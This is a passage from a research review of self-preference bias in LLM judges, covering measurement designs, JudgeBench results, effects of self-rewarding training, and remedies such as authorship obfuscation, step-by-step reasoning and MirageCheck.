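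This could produce much of the pattern without any self-preference. When a model verifies its own answers, a stronger judge is also a stronger solver, so false acceptance may rise with ability. When it judges answers from other families, the set of solvers stays nearly the same, so a better judge catches more of the same errors. Reasoning training causes the same complication because it changes the model both as solver and as judge. A fair comparison would hold the solver fixed and compare its verdicts on its own answers with those of equally capable judges.

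### A regression on the model's choices

A direct test for typicality would take many pairs of a model's own answers and estimate which features predict its choice:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β₁ · (difference in correctness) + β₂ · (difference in length) + β₃ · (1 if A comes first, −1 if B does) + λ · (difference in log-probability)

A positive λ would mean that the judge prefers the more typical of two equally correct and equally long answers. The log-probability should be an average per token, so that it doesn't just measure length. The regression should also include how often each final answer occurs, since a common answer can be worded unusually.

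No published study appears to fit such a regression to a model's choices among its own samples. The closest examples use answers from several models. Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality, length and position when judges compared answers from different model families, and the same-family advantage hardly changed. Jin and colleagues compared a judge's own errors with those of other models, but their regression had no term for typicality.

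An answer's frequency among the samples and a judge's opinion of it contain partly different information. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) combined the two to choose from pools of eight candidates, and recovered correct minority answers more often than a majority vote did. The judge ranked candidates almost equally well from the final answers alone (AUC 0.654, where 0.5 is chance) and from the reasoning alone (0.655), and better from both together (0.684).

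Whether a positive λ is an error depends on how well probability predicts correctness. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested how well uncertainty identifies wrong answers. On MMLU, a model's uncertainty about its own answer had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for another model's perplexity on that answer. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for a model's own uncertainty was much higher, between 0.78 and 0.86 in the paper's selected results. These figures come from comparing answers to different questions, so they don't establish that the more probable of two answers to the same question is more likely to be right.

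### The crossed test

To isolate a model's bias towards its own typical errors, researchers could have several models write candidates for the same questions and then have every model choose from every pool. If s(i, j) is the accuracy of judge j on candidates by model i, then

s(i, j) = μ + pool(i) + judge(j) + δ · (1 if i = j) + error

Żatuchin used the same design for product descriptions, but measured preference rather than accuracy. The pool term accounts for some models' candidates being harder to choose from, and the judge term accounts for some judges being better than others. A negative δ would mean that a model chooses less accurately from its own candidates than these two terms predict.

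The judges should also be equally accurate on the questions in each pool. Similar overall scores aren't enough, because when a pool contains both right and wrong answers, the question is difficult for the model that generated them. Another model may choose correctly because it can answer the question itself. Roytburg and colleagues faced a similar problem and matched answers question by question instead of matching models by average ability.

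This test doesn't appear to have been run in full. The closest published result comes from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and formed 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. They built another 270 pairs the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Both models judged both sets, seeing each pair in both orders.

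| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs | Accuracy on Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Each model did worse than the other model on its own answers, by 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 9.1 for Claude. In the formula above, δ is −8.4 points. Contradictory verdicts in the two orders also counted as mistakes, so Claude's 44.8% doesn't mean that it usually preferred the wrong answer.

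A preference for one's own errors would produce this result, but so could the selection of questions. Tan and colleagues chose questions on which the model that wrote the answers was inconsistent, without requiring the same of the other judge. When the two models answered the questions behind GPT-4o's pairs directly, Claude was right 64.6% of the time and GPT-4o 54.6%. These figures are so close to their accuracy as judges that Claude's advantage on this set may come entirely from being better at answering the questions.

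Other experiments include parts of the crossed test. Zhao and colleagues had the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash judge the 200 candidates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written. Flash chose a correct answer for 84 of the 140 reasoning problems, compared with 97 when Pro judged its own candidates. An outside judge is therefore not always better. But Flash is the weaker model, and the researchers don't report Pro's choices among Flash's candidates.

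*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) used 33 judges and reward models to choose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Individual judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5%, so differences in skill could easily hide a bias of a few points. Because all the candidates came from one model, the experiment can't separate δ from the judge's general ability.

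Lu and colleagues have the most suitable data, since each of 21 post-trained models judged answers from the same set of solvers. Fitting separate terms for solver, judge and self-verification would show how much of the difference between their settings remains after accounting for solver and judge effects. This analysis would cover how models accept or reject answers, but testing how they choose among answers would still require new judgments.

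### When the selected answers become training data

In self-rewarding training, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, a model's choices among its own responses affect what it writes later. The model writes several responses to an instruction and scores them. Training then makes it more likely to write responses like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write responses like the lowest-scoring one. The improved model repeats the process.

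Jiang and colleagues note that the gains seem to diminish after a few rounds, and suggest that models' poor judgment of their own answers may be the reason, though they did not test this explanation. They don't regard their results as evidence against the method. Training needs only a pair of responses in the right order, and a model may be able to tell its highest-scoring response from its lowest-scoring one even when it can't identify the single best.

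A preference for typical answers could accumulate over the rounds. As an idealised example, suppose that after each round the model writes answers with the same frequencies at which it selected them from a large pool. There are two possible answers, and the right one has a quality advantage of 0.3 on the log-odds scale. If L is the log-odds of writing the wrong answer, each round changes it to

L(next) = (1 + λ) · L − 0.3

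The table shows how often the model then gives the right answer.

| Starting accuracy | λ | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 47% | 62% |
| 40% | 1 | 38% | 24% |
| 60% | 0 | 67% | 79% |
| 60% | 1 | 75% | More than 99% |

Without a preference for typicality, the model improves on both questions. With λ = 1, it improves faster on the question it usually gets right but gets worse on the other, even though the judge still rates the right answer higher on quality. The wrong answer comes to dominate whenever its initial log-odds exceed 0.3/λ. Real training doesn't reproduce the selected frequencies exactly, and a developer can add answers from other sources. Average accuracy could still rise while the model becomes more likely to repeat its most common mistakes, so detecting the problem would require tracking the questions it usually got wrong before training.

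## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

Most remedies for self-preference target judges that compare their own answers with other models' answers. Removing the bonus a judge gives its own text helps in that case, but it doesn't change the ranking when all the candidates come from the judge's own model, because they all get the same bonus. A remedy for that case has to weaken the judge's preference for typical answers or help it detect the errors its model usually makes.

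### Disguising who wrote an answer

If a judge favours its own wording, changing that wording should reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng had Llama-3.3-70B replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms and left the other model's answer unchanged. The questions were the multiple-choice ones about long texts described earlier. The table shows how often four judges picked the right answer when their own was wrong, and how often they recognised their own text.

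| Judge | Right answer picked, before → after | Own text recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The researchers attribute the gains to weaker recognition, but these numbers fit that explanation poorly. Mistral gained the most, although it had rarely identified its own text before the change and its recognition fell by only 1.2 points. Human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, which suggests that the synonyms didn't make the answers worse. Judges also changed their votes more when the altered answer was their own than when another model had written it. A preference for familiar wording would explain this just as well as recognition does, since a synonym replaces a word the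 judge found likely with one it finds less likely.

The disguise can also make a judge less willing to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Some judges may have had no bias to correct. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same dataset, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured their own wrong answers less than substitutes from other models, although Llama-4-Scout favoured its own by 6.5 points more.

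Restyling programs had a larger effect. Mahbub and Feng took code written by two Llama judges, had another model rewrite it in a different style, and checked that it still gave the same outputs. Averaged over six opponents, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in cases where its own code had failed rose from 32% to 48%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 25% to 30%. Some of these comparisons may rest on as few as six programs.

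Rewriting all the candidates in one style, preferably with a different model, should reduce the effect of wording on the judge's choice. Disguising the author can't help when the same model wrote every candidate, and changing two words in one candidate would only put that candidate at a disadvantage. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers reduced the measured bias by 30% to 61%, but those answers came from different models. Rewriting 64 candidates takes 64 calls, about 1% of the calls in the knockout tournament described at the start.

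Rewriting the answers in a uniform style can repair a faulty step or introduce one, in which case the judge assesses a different solution from the one the system returns. Even if the rewriter changes only the style, a judge can still favour a wrong answer because it agrees with the content, as in Mahbub and Feng's rewording test.

A simpler option is to show the judge only the final answers, which removes the wording. In the earlier experiment with pools of eight candidates, the judge's rankings were only slightly worse when it saw final answers alone than when it saw full solutions. This method doesn't help with proofs or essays, because the text itself is the answer.

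### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that must answer with one letter has little chance to find its own mistake, so Chen and colleagues compared immediate verdicts with verdicts given after step-by-step reasoning. As a third condition, they tested models trained to reason at length. The table shows how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one (the harmful rate), averaged over five judges. The average number of reasoning tokens is in brackets.

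| | No reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% (0) | 29% (157) | 22% (981) |
| MMLU | 66% (0) | 54% (170) | 49% (479) |
| MBPP+ | 52% (0) | 32% (281) | 11% (1,348) |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate for every judge on every task. Each judge saw the same answers with and without it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning. The long-reasoning results are harder to interpret because they come from separate models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models judged their own answers, so the mistakes they had to detect were also different.

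Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with their control, which subtracts the judge's votes for other models' wrong answers. The average excess for the same five judges was:

| | No reasoning | Step by step | Judges whose excess fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +2.1 points | +8.5 points | 2 of 5 |
| MMLU | +12.8 points | +2.7 points | 5 of 5 |
| MBPP+ | +4.8 points | +2.1 points | 4 of 5 |

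They found limited and inconsistent evidence that reasoning reduces the bias. They describe a rise in self-preference on MMLU, but this is true only of the uncontrolled rate, which rose for four of the five judges while the excess fell for all five.

The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose reasoning helps a judge spot errors by any model, so that its votes for its own wrong answers fall from 60% to 30% and its votes for the substitutes fall from 50% to 20%. The harmful rate halves because the judge is more accurate, but the excess over the substitutes is still 10 points, so the judge is no less biased.

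That can't be the whole explanation, because the uncontrolled rates on MMLU also moved in opposite directions in the two studies. Roytburg and colleagues had far more examples with reasoning than without it (591 to 887 per judge on MMLU, against 58 to 145), so their two conditions cover different sets of questions. They didn't test long reasoning, which had the lowest harmful rates in the other study.

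Better judgment is useful to someone choosing among a model's own candidates, whether or not it counts as a reduction in bias. But a judge that works through the problem again may repeat the original error. A model that already reasons at length while answering may also gain little from doing so again, which is how Lu and colleagues explain why reasoning models are weak at verifying their own answers. The 6,300 comparisons in the knockout example would need about 1 million tokens of step-by-step reasoning, or 6 million of long reasoning, at the token counts for MATH500.

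### Comparing one aspect at a time

A judge giving an overall verdict must weigh several qualities at once. Yang and colleagues argue, by analogy with research on human working memory, that this load encourages shortcuts. They instead have the judge compare the two answers on one aspect of quality at a time. This requires only a different prompt, and it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would lower a bias of 30 points to about 21.

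Part of the reduction in self-preference could come from the judge giving more consistent verdicts, because the measure used can change with consistency even when the judge's preferences stay the same.

A list of criteria alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the bias. It made almost no difference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, but those judges ranked eight answers together, so the study didn't test separate comparisons for each aspect.

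When all the candidates come from one model, separate verdicts on correctness and fluency would let a developer prioritize correctness and ignore fluency, where typical wording probably has the most influence. Separate verdicts would help less with shared errors, because a judge that mistakes a common wrong answer for the right one will also rate it highly for accuracy. Each added aspect requires another verdict on every pair.

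### MirageCheck: looking for evidence that separates two answers

Jin and colleagues designed a remedy for the case in which a model checks its own work. Since a second attempt at a question usually reproduced the error, MirageCheck uses that attempt only to decide what to look for in the image. It applies only to answers that the judge has already accepted, and it has three steps:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which gives a rival. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image. If the first answer was two kidney stones and the rival is three, the question might be whether there is a separate bright spot in the lower part of the left kidney.
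2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and this question. It records what it observes without knowing either answer.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The first answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it.

If the model reports the extra spot in the second step, the third step favours three stones and the system rejects the original answer, but the rival answer gets no vote.

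Jin and colleagues tested this on the six models and five datasets from their audit. The strongest alternative was self-grounded verification (SGV), in which the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the answer. The table shows averages over all 30 model-dataset pairs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so the middle column can be calculated from the other two.

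| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 84% | 55.5% |
| SGV | 59% | 74% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% | 61.2% |

The paper reports that MirageCheck lowers false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with SGV, although the averages in its results imply 19.4. Either reduction is large, but MirageCheck also rejects 38% of right answers, compared with 16% for an ordinary self-check. If a model were right 41% of the time and each method had its average error rates, 52% of the answers accepted with MirageCheck would be right, compared with 44% with an ordinary self-check.

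All three steps seem to contribute. On a subset of one dataset, false acceptance was 53% with the full method, 72% without Contrast, and 69% without either Measure or Bind. In the five-round revision loop described earlier, ordinary checking lowered accuracy. MirageCheck kept it at its starting level of about 41%, so repeated revision still wasn't worthwhile.

This remedy suits within-model selection better than the others because it targets errors that a model repeats. A pool of candidates would make the first step easier, since any candidate with a different final answer can serve as the rival. For the fence problem, the answers 12 and 13 differ on whether both ends need a post. A useful check would be counting the posts in a 10-metre fence with the same spacing. That fence has three posts, one more than the number of gaps, which supports 13. Jin and colleagues tested only small models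 on medical images, so it isn't known whether models can find such checks for harder problems in text. The method adds at least three calls for each accepted answer.

### Using a judge from another model family

A different model is less likely to repeat the same mistakes, and in the study by Lu and colleagues, verification helped most when the judge came from another family. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) adds some evidence from other biases, such as deference to a cited authority. It used a second judge to audit the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B. An auditor from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to misleading cues, and which auditor from another family worked best depended on the type of cue.

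An outside judge may favour its own relatives, however. Awuni and colleagues measured this with judges that never saw their own text. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because it mixes favouritism with quality. By that method, Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16 points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers instead compared how strongly different judges supported the same family's answers:

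| Family | Extra support from its own judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 points (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 points (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Yi 1.5 | 7.6 points (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 points (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Average | 6.7 points (5.3 to 8.4) |

Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Swapping the order of the answers probably did, because 55.4% of the pairs got opposite verdicts in the two orders and were counted as ties. The effect averaged 21.1 points among the remaining pairs, but these are a selected group that gives more weight to judges whose verdicts changed less often with order.

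Other evidence is mixed. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. Żatuchin found a small family effect of −2.2 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they were the only related pair in the data, and one pair is too few to rule out favouritism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge AI agents' explanations of how neural networks work internally. On one measure, each judge scored the agent built on its own model 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the other judge did. On the other measure, the Gemini judge gave both agents higher scores than the GPT judge did. The study used the lower of the two judges' scores for each example, so neither judge could raise a result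 alone.

A judge's bias toward models from its own family matters less when one model wrote all the candidates. If the judge comes from another family, no candidate benefits from that bias. A judge that scores all of the model's text too low will still rank the candidates in the same order, but it may reject answers it should accept. The family bias returns if the pool also includes answers from the judge's own family.

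An outside judge still prefers wording that it finds typical, and its preference may even resemble the first model's, given the shared taste that Żatuchin found. Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes, and a weaker judge's lack of skill can outweigh the benefit of its independence.

| Remedy | Source of bias targeted | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the judge's own answer | Recognition and familiar wording | Four judges 3 to 7 points more accurate when their own answer was wrong | One extra call; some right answers lost; no use among own candidates |
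| One style for all candidates, or final answers only | Typical wording | Rewriting cut bias by 30% to 61% between different models; no test on own candidates | One call per candidate and possible changes in content, or loss of the reasoning |
| Step-by-step or long reasoning | Failure to notice own errors | Step by step, harmful rate on MATH500 down from 50% to 29%; mixed results under control | About 160 to 1,350 tokens per verdict |
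| Separate aspects | Shortcuts in overall verdicts | Bias down 31.5% on average | One verdict per aspect |
| MirageCheck | Repeated errors | False acceptance down 14.6 points compared with SGV | At least three extra calls; 38% of right answers rejected |
| Judge from another family | Shared errors | Larger verifier gains than self-checking | A second capable model; family favouritism of 3 to 8 points in mixed pools |
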